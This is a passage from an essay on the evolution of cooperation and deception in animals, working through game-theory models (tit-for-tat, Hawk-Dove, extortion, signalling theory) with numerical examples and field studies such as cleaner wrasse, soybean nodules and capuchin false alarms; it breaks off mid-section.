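Hamilton's rule supports Kropotkin's account of mutual aid within families and herds, though relatives that stay close together also compete for food, which can cancel part of the benefit of helping. It gives much less support to Margulis's version of the argument, because members of different species have no recent common ancestor from which both could have inherited a gene for helping.

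### Meeting again

Unrelated animals can cooperate if they are likely to meet again. Suppose that after each round there is a chance *δ* of another with the same partner. Garcia and Traulsen's *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (2025) gives the average number of rounds as 1/(1 − *δ*). An animal playing tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. Two such animals each earn (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *δ*) in total. A constant defector that meets one of them earns *b* in the first round and nothing afterwards. Tit-for-tat therefore holds out against defectors when

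*δ* > *c*/*b*

With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the chance of another round must be above one third, so partners need to meet only slightly more than 1.5 times on average. But this is not enough for tit-for-tat to spread in a population of defectors, because the first animal to try it gives help and gets none back.

| Chance of another round | Average rounds | Tit-for-tat meets its own kind | Defector meets tit-for-tat | Share of tit-for-tat needed to spread |
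|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 2.7 | 3 | Never spreads |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 3 | 50% |
| 90% | 10 | 20 | 3 | 5.6% |
| 99% | 100 | 200 | 3 | 0.5% |

Constant defection is stable in every row because a lone cooperator always does worse than the defectors around it. Selection can therefore preserve cooperation where it could not have started cooperation. A small cluster of relatives could get cooperation past the threshold.

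Tit-for-tat became famous by winning both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980. However, *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* describes how one accidental defection can make two tit-for-tat players retaliate against each other again and again. Tit-for-tat also isn't evolutionarily stable by the definition given at the start, because animals that always cooperate do just as well among tit-for-tat players. Their numbers can drift upwards until defectors have enough victims to return.

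Whether cooperation wins also depends on the players' surroundings. In *Critical dynamics in the evolution of stochastic strategies* (2010), simulated strategies evolved to cooperate when players could predict their opponents well enough and to defect when they could not. In *Collaboration drives phase transitions towards cooperation in prisoner's dilemma* (2026), Bairagya, Newton and Chakraborty placed players in a ring and let neighbours sometimes choose their strategies jointly. Defection won below a critical level of such collaboration, and cooperation persisted above it. In both models, as in the table, premise 4 is true only once conditions pass a threshold.

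### Leaving or punishing a cheat

A player using tit-for-tat defects after its partner defects. A victim may also be able to switch partners or cut off the cheat's supplies. Biologists have tested both of these responses in partnerships between species, where kinship can't explain the cooperation.

The bluestreak cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, eats parasites off larger fish, known as its clients. On the Great Barrier Reef, Alexandra Grutter found that one cleaner inspects about 2,300 fish and eats about 1,200 parasites a day. But the cleaner prefers the protective mucus on a client's skin, so it always has a reason to cheat by eating mucus instead. In 2005 Redouan Bshary and Grutter offered captive cleaners plates of prawn and fish flakes, which the cleaners liked less than prawn. If a cleaner ate prawn, the researchers either took the plate away or chased the fish with it. The cleaners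 learned to eat more flakes.

Wild clients do much the same. Those that range over several cleaning stations tend to go to a different one after a bite, while those with only one cleaner nearby chase it. Cleaners rarely bite clients that could eat them.

Legumes such as soybeans house bacteria in small lumps on their roots, called nodules. The bacteria convert nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them sugar. Since one plant houses many strains, a strain could use the sugar for its own growth while the others supplied the nitrogen. In 2003 Toby Kiers and colleagues replaced the air around whole soybean root systems, half root systems and single nodules with argon and oxygen, leaving the bacteria no nitrogen to convert. Bacteria that supplied no nitrogen reproduced about half as much as those that did, possibly because the plant let less oxygen into their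 nodules.

Such a sanction outweighs the benefit of cheating unless a cheat would otherwise reproduce more than twice as fast as an honest strain. The experiment did not measure that benefit, because its bacteria were ordinary cooperators that had no nitrogen to convert and may not have saved any energy. Sanctions work poorly when two strains share a nodule, because the plant can't starve one without starving the other. This may partly explain why poor nitrogen suppliers are still common in many soils.

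Under premise 2, the disadvantage of exploitation is the energy the exploiter uses, but biting a client or keeping sugar uses hardly any. These cheats lose out because their partners punish them. This is a problem for premise 5, since a client that stopped reacting to bites would soon get more of them.

### Hawks and doves

The closest formal version of the energy argument is the Hawk-Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973. Two animals want the same prize, worth *V*. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and an injury costs *C*. A dove threatens but retreats if the other animal attacks. Two doves settle the matter without injury, and each gets the prize half the time. With *V* = 4 and *C* = 10, the average payoffs are:

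| | Opponent is a hawk | Opponent is a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −3 | 4 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 2 |

When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 10, which averages −3, so fighting is as wasteful as premise 2 supposes. But the first hawk in a population of doves never meets another hawk, so it gets 4 while the doves get 2, and hawks multiply. As hawks become common, they meet each other more often and their payoff falls. Biologists call this frequency dependence, meaning that a strategy's payoff depends on how common it is.

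Hawks and doves do equally well when the share of hawks is *V*/*C*, here 40%. The average payoff is then 1.2, compared with 2 if all were doves. Two hawks meet in 16% of contests, but at least one hawk takes part in 64%, so counting only fights would considerably understate how rough life is for a dove.

| Cost of injury | Stable share of hawks | Contests that become fights | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
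| 3 | 100% | 100% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 40% | 16% | 1.2 |
| 20 | 20% | 4% | 1.6 |
| 40 | 10% | 1% | 1.8 |

The energy argument is right that fighting becomes rarer as it becomes more harmful. The population as a whole even does better when injuries are worse. But hawks never disappear completely, however severe the injuries, because a rare hawk almost always meets doves and gets the prize without a fight. When the harm from an injury is smaller than the value of the prize, no doves remain.

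Animals can avoid the loss by following a convention in which each plays hawk when it already holds the prize and dove when it doesn't. Nobody fights, and the average payoff returns to 2. A hawk that enters this population averages only 0.5, and a dove averages 1, half of what it would get by following the convention. The convention is therefore evolutionarily stable. Every owner is still ready to fight, though an observer who saw no fights might conclude that the animals were peaceful.

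### Extortion

Repeated play protects cooperators from simple defectors, but a cleverer opponent may still take more than its share. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson published a set of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that allow one player to enforce "a unilateral claim to an unfair share of rewards", as *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) quotes them. They named these zero-determinant strategies after the mathematics in their proof. One of them, which McAvoy (2025) gives as an example, earns exactly twice what the opponent earns. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, this rule does so over a long game:

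| Last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 80% |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 30% |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 50% |
| Both defected | 0% |

An opponent that always cooperates with an extortioner averages 1.14 units per round, and the extortioner averages 2.29. An opponent that always defects gets nothing, so one that gradually adjusts its play to increase its own payoff ends up cooperating every time. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) notes that the extortioner then gets more than the 2 units it would get from mutual cooperation.

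The result seemed to undermine decades of work on reciprocity. Singer writes in *How game theory calls cooperation into question* that it troubled the biologist Joshua Plotkin because animals so often help each other. Vampire bats, for example, give blood to group members that have failed to feed.

But a strategy that beats its opponents may not spread through a population. When two extortioners meet, each would have to earn twice what the other does, which is possible only if both earn nothing. An extortioner also earns nothing against tit-for-tat. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) found that zero-determinant strategies are not evolutionarily stable and evolve into less coercive ones. The example above shows why. In a population of only extortioners and unconditional cooperators, extortioners would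 spread while they were rare but stop at 20%, because above that share they would meet each other too often.

Adami goes too far when he writes in a later letter, Inference's *Card Hero*, that selfish strategies are "doomed for ultimate extinction". Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, agree that extortion is not the final outcome in large populations, where it can even help cooperation get started. But it can persist in very small populations, and it does particularly well when two separate populations evolve against each other, such as a host species and the microbes inside it. This last case matters most for exploitation between species. Extortionate hosts play against microbes, not other hosts, so they never suffer from meeting their own kind.

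People don't always resist extortion either. In one early experiment, they gave in to it only partly and punished computer opponents that used it, even when this lowered their own scores. But *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) used longer games and found that extortionate programs scored higher against people than generous ones did.

### Recognizing the opponent

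The most optimistic recent result is in *Emergence of cooperation due to opponent-specific responses in Prisoner's Dilemma* (Morozov and Feigel, 2026). The paper reports high levels of cooperation without assuming that players are related, live in a structured population or have any explicit arrangement to repay favours.

In the standard model, each individual has the same probability of cooperating with everyone. Morozov and Feigel let that probability vary with the opponent, so an individual might be generous to its own group and a second group but cheat a third. Morozov told Nautilus that these preferences emerge by themselves as the population evolves. He gave payoffs of 10 each for mutual cooperation and 0 each for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector gains 20 and the cooperator loses 10. This is the donation game with *b* = 20 and *c* = 10.

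A calculation with these payoffs shows why recognition matters so much. Suppose nearly everyone belongs to one type, whose members cooperate with each other 90% of the time and so average 9 points. Then a mutant appears that always defects.

| How often residents cooperate with the mutant | Mutant's average | Residents' average | Does the mutant spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, because they can't tell it apart | 18 | 9 | Yes |
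| 60% | 12 | 9 | Yes |
| 45% | 9 | 9 | Breaks even |
| 30% | 6 | 9 | No |

The first row is the standard model, in which residents have to treat the mutant as they treat each other. If they can treat it differently, the mutant fails when they are less than half as generous to it as to their own type. Residents only need to treat the mutant as a stranger and trust strangers less, even if they don't know it is a cheat.

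This also explains why a successful type may collapse. A type spreads quickly when many others help it and it gives little back. But once it has taken over, its members mostly meet each other, so their payoff depends on how they treat their own type. They average 9 points if they cooperate with each other 90% of the time, but only 1 if they do so 10% of the time. Morozov called the first outcome "basically a paradise" and said that a society with the second eventually collapses.

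The researchers studied the model mathematically and in simulations, some of which used populations of neural networks playing repeated games. The project began with such networks, which kept evolving to cooperate for reasons Feigel couldn't explain. Steigman (2026), in *Cooperation Beats Selfishness More Often Than Scientists Thought*, reports that populations evolved towards cooperation across thousands of simulations and that cooperative communities withstood new defectors. But she also describes two populations followed for 2,000 generations, one that became almost fully cooperative and one that collapsed into selfishness. Opponent-specific responses therefore make cooperation possible, and apparently common, but don't guarantee it.

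A cooperative population also doesn't necessarily last. Morozov described a repeating cycle in which one group dominates for a while, a new mutant begins to outcompete it, and a chaotic period follows until another group takes over. This fits poorly with the idea that selection steadily replaces exploitation with cooperation. An agent born in the middle of a long stable period would have good reason to trust its neighbours, but it could learn little from that experience about when the period will end.

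The phrase "without special rules" is fair when the model is compared with tit-for-tat, in which players respond to what a partner did last time. Here they need only respond to who the partner is, and the model doesn't require reputation scores or family ties. But Morozov and Feigel write in their summary that the mechanism "requires consistent opponent recognition during multiple encounters". Players have to tell opponents apart, respond to the same opponent in the same way each time, and meet often enough for this to matter. In the terms of *Redefining Fitness*, recognition is a new way to satisfy the usual condition that cooperators receive more help than defectors.

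Many organisms can tell partners apart at least roughly. Some amoebae and yeasts carry a gene that makes cells stick to other cells with the same gene, and microbes may also be able to distinguish partners by their chemistry. Recognition is much harder among strangers that meet once, or when a cheat can look like a cooperator. The first row of the table shows what such a mimic would earn. Morozov told Nautilus that opponents who hide or blur their recognizable features are left for future research, so the model does not yet cover deception, which is half of premise 1.

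Garcia and Traulsen argue that results in this field depend heavily on which strategies researchers allow. Defectors always win when each player has only one probability of cooperating, and the new result shows how much that restriction matters. Allowing disguises might change the outcome again.

*To clean or not to clean* (2026), a companion model by the same two researchers, gives a result less favourable to cooperation. In the model, people share equipment, for instance in a gym, and can clean it before use, after use, both or neither. Cleaning afterwards protects the next user, while cleaning beforehand protects only oneself. Across a broad range of infection severity and cleaning effort, the population settles into a mix that includes a sizeable share of cheaters, who never clean. If infection becomes serious enough or cleaning easy enough, the cheaters disappear abruptly.

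Cooperation doesn't necessarily replace cheating. The population can end up with everyone cleaning the equipment after use or with everyone cleaning it before use, and when infections are very harmful, the second outcome can usually be reached from more starting points. In that outcome, exploitation disappears only because each person assumes the equipment is dirty, which is the opposite of the trust that premise 5 recommends.

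### Why predators and prey are different

A lion and an antelope don't face a Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so both would gain if they could trust each other. A lion gains nothing by leaving an antelope alone. The conditions that favor cooperation are also missing, since the two animals are not close relatives and a dead antelope can't retaliate, change partners or withhold anything from the lion.

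A predator should spare its prey only if the living animal is worth more to it than the carcass. Suppose the carcass is worth *M* units, the prey could provide *v* units at each meeting, and the chance of another meeting is *δ*. Sparing it then pays when

*v*/(1 − *δ*) > *M*

In the invented hunt, the carcass was worth 100 units. If the prey could provide 5 units at each meeting and the chance of another meeting was 90%, its services would be worth 50 units in total, so the predator would still gain more by eating it. Most prey have nothing to offer, so *v* is zero.

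A predator might do better to spare an antelope and eat its offspring later. Suppose the antelope provides 100 units of meat if eaten now, and its offspring would provide 300. A predator with the plain to itself would gain by waiting, as a farmer does with livestock. But if ten predators share the plain equally, the one that waits gives up 100 units now and gets only 30 later. Its rivals get the rest, so selection favours predators that don't wait.

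Prey also have more at stake than predators. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs called this the life-dinner principle in 1979, because a rabbit runs for its life and a fox only for its dinner. A fox that loses the race can hunt again and still have cubs, while a rabbit that loses will never breed again. Selection should therefore act more strongly on the rabbit's ability to escape than on the fox's ability to catch it.

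This may be one reason that wild dogs and cheetahs fail in most of their chases, although a predator that uses little energy on a chase can also attempt many hopeless ones. As prey become harder to catch, selection on predators increases too, because those that rarely catch anything starve, so the principle does not imply that predation will disappear.

The Hawk-Dove game fits somewhat better, since the attacker wants a prize and may be hurt. But most prey can't do much damage. If the benefit of a meal outweighs the risk of injury, the stable share of hawks among predators is 100%. When prey are dangerous, such as buffalo and porcupines, predators often choose easier victims.

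Cooperation evolves much more easily among the predators themselves, because members of a pack are often related, meet every day and can recognize one another. Király, Varga and Garay (2026), in *Evolutionary path from a prisoner's dilemma to a harmony game*, modelled predators that hunt in pairs and allowed a physical trait to evolve along with their behaviour. Evolution changed the payoffs until the hunters no longer faced a social dilemma. This result strongly favours premise 4, although the hunters are cooperating to kill prey.

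The cleaner wrasse is one of the few animals worth more to a predator alive than eaten. It weighs only a few grams, so a grouper gets little food from eating one. If the grouper instead lets the wrasse clean inside its mouth and swim out again, it loses some parasites and can come back for another cleaning the next day.

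## What does deception cost the deceiver?

Premise 2 says that exploitation uses the exploiter's energy and reduces its fitness. But deception often takes little energy, and it can save some, as it does for the cuckoo. For decades, biologists' leading theory of why animals don't lie more was that signals are honest because sending them takes energy or otherwise reduces fitness. This theory supports the energy argument less than it seems to, because the animals that waste energy in it are the honest ones.

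### The handicap principle

The Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed the theory in 1975 to explain ornaments such as the peacock's train. He argued that these ornaments evolve because they are dangerous. A male that survives with a huge train has shown that he is strong, since a weak male couldn't survive with one. Darwin had thought that the ornaments evolve despite the danger, because they attract mates. Zahavi called such ornaments handicaps and later extended the idea to all signals, writing that "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly". He also thought that the cost had to be wasteful, and that signals evolve under a special kind of selection that favours waste over efficiency.

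The idea was very controversial until 1990, when the biologist Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that seemed to prove it. In Grafen's example, a male's fitness is

w = p^r × q^a

The first part, p^r, is his mating success, which rises with *p*, the response he gets from females (*r* is a constant). The second part, q^a, is his chance of survival, where *q* is his quality, between 0 and 1, and *a* is how strongly he advertises. Suppose a strong male has a quality of 0.7 and a weak one 0.5, and each raises his advertising from 1 to 2. The strong male's chance of survival falls from 70% to 49%, and the weak male's from 50% to 25%. If the bigger display multiplies mating success by 1.6, the strong male's fitness rises by 12% and the weak male's falls by 20%. Females can trust the bigger display because only the strong male gains from it.

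Grafen concluded that any character that signals quality "must be a handicap", and the handicap principle became the standard textbook explanation of honesty. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that biologists accepted it by mistake, because Grafen's model doesn't contain a handicap in Zahavi's sense. Each male in the model chooses the display that gives him the highest fitness, so none wastes anything. If a weak male exaggerated, he would lose more in survival than he gained in matings, so he doesn't. Penn and Számadó think the model supports a different idea that Zahavi published in 1977, that males adjust their displays to what they can bear. They also found no evidence that signals are honest because they are costly, although many signals are both honest and costly.

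### Honest signals can be free

Suppose a signal brings any sender a benefit of 5. A weak sender would lose 7 by faking it, for a net loss of 2, so it stays silent. A strong sender loses nothing by signalling. The signal is therefore honest, and those who send it lose nothing. The first row of the table shows this case, and the other rows change the losses.

| Cost to strong sender | Cost to weak sender | Strong sender's net gain | Weak sender's net gain | Result |
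|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 5 | −2 | Honest and free |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | −2 | Honest and costly |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | Costly, but everyone signals |
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 | Free for the strong, and everyone signals |

A signal's reliability depends on how much a sender would lose by cheating, and the energy an honest sender uses is a poor guide to that loss. Strong senders lose nothing by signalling in either the first row or the last, so measuring only them would not show that the signal is reliable in one and worthless in the other. Honest senders lose the most in the third row, where the signal gives the receiver no information.

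Unequal benefits can also keep signals honest, as *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) explains in an analysis of how AI may weaken signals that depend on mental effort. Suppose every chick loses 3 units by begging, and a meal is worth 5 units to a hungry chick but only 1 to a full one. Begging would give the hungry chick a net gain of 2 and the full one a net loss of 2, so only the hungry one begs.

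If sender and receiver want the same outcome, the sender has no reason to lie, so signals can be honest without requiring any effort or sacrifice. Számadó and Penn discuss an experiment in which birds had to make shuttle flights to send a signal. This effort kept the signals honest when the birds' interests conflicted, but had no effect when their interests were the same. The receivers couldn't see the flights, which contradicts Zahavi's idea that signals are convincing because receivers can see the waste.

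### The trade-off account

The general mathematics comes from Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*. They started with a sender that wants more than the receiver should give, and worked out what would make the sender do best by asking for the receiver's preferred amount. The answer is a function *T*, which is added to the sender's benefit *B*:

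T = D − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)² + …

Here *z* is the amount the sender asks for and gets, and *ẑ* is the amount that is best for the receiver. B′ and B″ are the slope and curvature of the benefit, and *ε* is any positive number. The first term, *D*, is what the sender gains or loses by signalling honestly. The second term makes the slope of the sender's fitness zero at *ẑ*, and the third makes that point a peak.

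For example, suppose a chick gets a benefit of 10z − z² from *z* units of food. It would like 5 units, but its parent has other chicks to feed and does best by giving it 3. At 3 units the slope of the benefit curve is 4 and its curvature is −2, so with *ε* set to 1 the third term disappears and *T* is D − 4(z − 3). The chick therefore loses 4 for each extra unit it asks for. If it asks for 5 units instead of 3, its benefit rises from 21 to 25, but it loses 8 by asking, so it is 4 worse off.

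The chick ends up 4 worse off whatever the value of *D*. If *D* is −12, honest begging itself leaves the chick 12 worse off. If *D* is zero, honest begging does no harm, and if it is positive, the chick gains from begging even before it is fed. *D* is the same whatever the chick asks for, so it can't change which request is best. In models like Grafen's, which multiply mating success by survival, the three terms are not independent, but Számadó and colleagues show that honest signals can still be harmless or even beneficial to the signaller.

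This refutes the claim that honest signals must be costly, but it doesn't show how many have no cost. Standard models assume that a stronger signal always costs more and that the weakest senders bear no cost. Honest signals are costly under those assumptions, which may be realistic for many animals. The 2023 model also covers only honest outcomes, so it doesn't rule out a population settling into a partly dishonest one.

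An experiment with people supports the trade-off account. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) describes a game played by 196 students in Budapest, in which senders of "high" or "low" quality chose between two signals. Receivers decided whether to give the sender a prize of 1,200 forints, and were rewarded for giving it only to high-quality senders. In some games the stronger signal cost both types the same as the weaker one. In others it cost both types 1,500 forints more, which is more than the prize. In the rest it cost low-quality senders 1,500 more but high-quality senders only 200 more. The researchers also varied whether high-quality senders paid for the stronger signal, used it free or received money for it.

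| Condition | Honest signals |
|---|---|
| Both signals cost the same | 49% |
| Stronger signal costs everyone 1,500 more | 56% |
| Stronger signal costs low-quality senders 1,500 more, high-quality 200 more | 71% |
| High-quality senders receive money for the stronger signal | 59% |
| High-quality senders use it free | 57% |
| High-quality senders pay for it | 60% |

Honesty depended strongly on the difference between the two types, while the cost to honest senders had no significant effect. But honesty was far from complete even in the most honest condition, where receivers made the right decision only 58% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The researchers also set all the costs, so the experiment can't show which animals face such costs.

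Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, extend the account to dishonest signals. They say an organism faces a trade-off when it can't increase one thing without reducing another. For example, an animal that spends more time courting has less time to feed (HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, *Why are some animal and human signals honest while others are deceptive*). According to the theory, signals are honest when individuals in different condition face different trade-offs, so that the same investment brings a strong animal more than a weak one. If they all face the same trade-off, the same signal is best for all of them and stops being informative. Edible butterflies can evolve the warning colours of poisonous ones because growing a wing pattern involves the same trade-off for both.

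The theory also predicts that animals may begin to exaggerate when they are close to death. Suppose the loss of 7 in the earlier example consists of offspring that a weak male would otherwise have in later years. If he has only a 50% chance of living that long, the expected loss is 3.5, and he gains by faking a signal worth 5. Many studies, though not all, have found that animals with poor survival prospects put more into reproduction.

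Számadó and colleagues expect deceptive signals to be just as costly as honest ones. A plover that fakes a broken wing attracts a predator to itself, but it benefits if it saves its chicks often enough. This is a serious problem for premise 2, because even a costly deception can spread.

A weakness of the theory is that almost everything an animal does involves some trade-off. To test it, biologists have to measure how much both strong and weak animals would gain and lose by signalling more strongly, and few have done so.

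### The reply from costly signalling

Defenders of costly signalling theory reply that it has always covered the costs of dishonesty as well as those of honest signalling. Jay Biernaskie and colleagues wrote in 2014 that its fundamental feature is the potential cost of faking a signal, and that honest senders may incur very little cost. Fraser similarly argues in *Costly signalling theories* that a signal still counts as costly signalling if animals are honest only because others punish liars.

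Fromhage and Henshaw (2022), in *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*, keep the link between large displays and high quality but drop the idea of a handicap. They point out that survival and mating success multiply to determine an animal's overall reproductive success, so an animal that puts everything into one of them does badly. Selection therefore favours a rough balance between the two, and under broad conditions males of higher quality have larger signals. *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026) still presents the handicap principle as part of the standard tradition, alongside later work on the cost of cheating.

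Much of this dispute is about terminology. Both sides would agree that the weak sender in the first example stays silent because 7 is more than 5. They differ more on how large a cost honest animals bear in practice, which doesn't affect premise 2. In the reply, the cost falls on the deceiver, as premise 2 requires, but it doesn't have to be energy, and if it works as a deterrent, no animal incurs it.

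### What deceivers pay

Deception can burden the deceiver in four ways: producing the signal, losing other opportunities, being punished when caught, and needing a larger brain. Biologists have most often measured the burden of producing signals, mainly honest ones, and have often found it smaller than they expected. Számadó and colleagues cite studies showing that a peacock's train doesn't hinder his movement, and that males with longer trains even take off faster. Chicks' begging calls also take far less effort than biologists had assumed.

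Some deceptions take less energy to produce than the honest version. A male fiddler crab's weak regrown claw probably takes less food to build and maintain than the original. An orchid without nectar saves sugar. The saving could be large, since Edward Southwick estimated in 1984 that common milkweed can use up to 37% of the energy it captures while in bloom to make nectar, although many plants use much less.

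Orchids also provide a rough measure of the opportunities lost through deception. If orchids with and without rewards were otherwise alike, the pollination rates that Ackerman and colleagues collected would mean that an orchid loses 44% of its pollinations by offering no reward. But the comparison is between species that differ in many other ways, so it can't show whether a particular orchid would gain by adding nectar. A plant that saves its sugar and is pollinated less often may still do well, because a single orchid fruit can contain thousands of seeds.

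Punishment can deter animals from faking signals that take little energy to make. *How online misinformation works* (2025) gives the example of small birds such as the house sparrow and Harris's sparrow, whose dark feathers act as badges of status and help them settle disputes without fighting. In the 1970s Sievert Rohwer dyed low-ranking Harris's sparrows to look dominant. High-ranking birds attacked them, and they didn't rise in rank. Dyed birds that also received testosterone behaved as aggressively as they looked, and they rose in rank. The dye added hardly any weight, so the other birds' response kept the first group from rising.

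In 1992, Marc Hauser found that rhesus monkeys that discovered food called to others in only 45% of trials. Silent monkeys caught with food suffered more aggression than those that had called, and silent females ate less than females that called. Searcy and Nowicki might not count silence as deception, but the study measures a penalty for concealing food.

How well punishment deters cheats depends on how often they are caught. If a lie brings a benefit of 5 and the penalty is 20, a liar gains on average as long as the chance of being caught is below 25%. At 10%, the expected penalty is 2, well below the benefit. Punishing also takes effort, so we need to explain why an animal would do it. A dominant sparrow has good reason to attack an impostor because the impostor is competing for its rank.

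Deception's demands on cognition are the hardest to measure. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy. The human brain makes up only about 2% of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of its resting energy. But a large brain also helps an animal find food and remember its companions, so we can't attribute all of that energy to deception. The link between neocortex size and recorded deception in primates doesn't show how much energy an extra lie takes, either. Most of the deceivers counted above need no extra intelligence, and the orchids among them have no brain.

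### Why lying bacteria almost vanish

In one computer model, a small disadvantage to the liar can be enough to suppress lying. Many bacteria use quorum sensing, releasing signal molecules and responding once the concentration shows that enough others are nearby. They can then make products that help only when many cells make them together. A liar releases the signal but doesn't make the product, so its neighbours may make it instead.

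In a few species the product is itself the signal. *Lactococcus lactis*, which is used to make cheese, produces nisin, which kills rival bacteria. A cell that can make nisin always leaks a little, so other cells can detect it. *Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication* (Czárán, Scheuring and colleagues, 2024) modelled this kind of system with 90,000 cells on a grid. Each cell could cooperate or not, send extra signals or not, and listen for signals or not, which gives eight types. Cooperators gave off a basic signal without using extra energy. Liars, which signalled without cooperating, had to use energy equal to 1%, 5% or 10% of a cell's basic upkeep to produce the same signal.

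The table shows the total running costs in one version of the model, where cooperation adds 20 units to a basic cost of 100 and a signal adds 1. If enough cells in a group of nine cooperate, costs fall by 80% for all nine, and cells with lower costs reproduce more.

| Type of cell | Cost with too few cooperators | Cost with enough cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates whatever the others do | 120 | 24 |
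| Liar | 101 | 20.2 |
| Silent and doesn't cooperate | 100 | 20 |

Liars survived only when sending and detecting signals both took little energy, and even then they were very rare. Cooperators that exaggerated their signals were no more common than new mutations would make them. Czárán and colleagues explain this by the extra energy liars need to produce the basic signal, which cooperators produce at no extra energy. The table suggests a further reason. If a lie induces nearby cells to cooperate, a silent neighbour gets much the same help as the liar without spending energy on the signal.

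This is the best evidence here for premise 2, because a cost of even 1% nearly eliminated lying. But it didn't eliminate exploitation. The silent cells, which freeload at no cost, usually survived beside the cooperators, and took over when cells moved around too much or when cooperation needed seven or more cells out of nine.

Most known quorum-sensing systems use a signal separate from the shared product, so a cooperator may have to use resources to make the signal, just as a false signaller does. In *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that infects people, some mutants neither respond to signals nor help make a shared enzyme, and they can grow faster than cells that do both. In earlier models where signalling took no resources, false signallers could also destabilize cooperation.

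### When cleverness is worth its cost

Lies can also fail, which raises the cost of each successful one. In Heller and Mohlin's model, the effective cost of deception is the cost of the extra cognitive ability it requires, divided by the probability that it succeeds. If several levels of ability are available, the effective cost is the lowest of these ratios.

Suppose there are three levels of ability above the basic one, with invented costs and chances of success. The last two columns show the average net gain for an individual that cheats basic-ability cooperators whenever its deception succeeds and cooperates otherwise.

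| Level | Cost | Chance of success | Cost ÷ chance | Net gain if cheating brings 3 | Net gain if cheating brings 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 20% | 5 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 50% | 4 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 100% | 6 | −3 | −1 |

The effective cost is 4, from the middle level. If cheating a cooperator brings 3, no higher level of ability is worth its cost. Everyone then keeps the basic ability and cooperates, so the cost deters deception without anyone incurring it. If cheating brings 5, individuals at level 3 can invade. In games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, the model then has no stable state. Heller and Mohlin suggest that the population might cycle endlessly between naive cooperation and periods in which more and less able individuals coexist and cooperate less.

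Cooperation in the model also depends on the strong assumption that when deception fails, both players see each other's preferences perfectly, so cooperators can punish anyone who would cheat them. Heller and Mohlin tried a version in which players sometimes fail to recognize an opponent's type even without deception. Cooperation in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma was then unstable, however much deception reduced the deceiver's fitness, because a cheat could go unrecognized by luck, without needing a better brain.

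Deception can be stable even when it wastes almost everything the players could have had. Heller and Mohlin show this with rock-paper-scissors, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose that 99% of players have a greater ability to deceive, which takes 1 point off their score but always wins 1 point from a naive opponent. Because they rarely meet naive players, they average −0.99. A naive player doesn't lose a point for the ability but loses 1 point to almost everyone it meets, so it also averages −0.99. If everyone were naive, they would all average zero. Premise 2 is right that deception greatly lowers the deceiver's score here, but a player that gave it up would do no better.

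The energy argument therefore works for deception when faking is a greater burden for those with a reason to fake, as it is for a weak male in Grafen's model or a deceptive bacterium. It fails when faking is little burden for them, as it often is when one species imitates another. A cuckoo needs about as much pigment to colour an egg like a warbler's as to colour it any other way.

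## Why does deception persist, and how much can victims tolerate?

Liars often lose little by lying, so the main limit on deception usually has to come from its victims, who stop responding to a signal that is false too often. How much deception they tolerate depends on what they can gain or lose.

### The receiver's threshold

Suppose a share *d* of signals is false. Compared with ignoring the signal, an animal gains *b* by responding to a true one and loses *k* by responding to a false one. On average it gains (1 − *d*)*b* − *dk*, so responding pays as long as

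*d* < *b*/(*b* + *k*)

If an animal gains *b* = 1 by responding to a true signal and loses *k* = 9 by responding to a false one, as when a small meal sometimes turns out to be a trap, it should stop responding once more than 10% of the signals are false. For an alarm call with *b* = 100 and *k* = 1, the threshold is about 99%. An animal that flees from 100 such calls, of which 95 are false, loses 95 units on the false calls and gains 500 from the five true ones.

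Deception is therefore frequency-dependent. Lying spreads while the share of false signals is below the threshold, because receivers still respond and liars benefit, but above the threshold receivers stop responding and liars lose that benefit. No general law keeps the share of false signals low, and if nothing else holds liars back, it should rise until it is close to the threshold, where receivers gain almost nothing from responding.

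In the earlier firefly example, 20% of flashes came from a predator. A male should then approach a flash only if a mating is worth at least a quarter of what he would lose by dying. In Premise 5, the reason for trust is that adversaries are few. Under this threshold, it can also make sense to trust some signals because ignoring them would be worse, even when nearly all of them are false.

### False alarms over bananas

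Tufted capuchin monkeys in Argentina's Iguazú National Park make a hiccuping call when they see a wild cat or a snake. In *Monkeys crying wolf?*, Wheeler (2009) tested whether they also use the call to get food. In 321 trials, Wheeler put pieces of banana on platforms hanging from trees, and observers followed one or two monkeys at a time until the food was gone. The observers counted an alarm as deceptive only if it was urgent, nothing resembling a predator was near, no other monkey had called in the previous minute, and the caller was not under attack.

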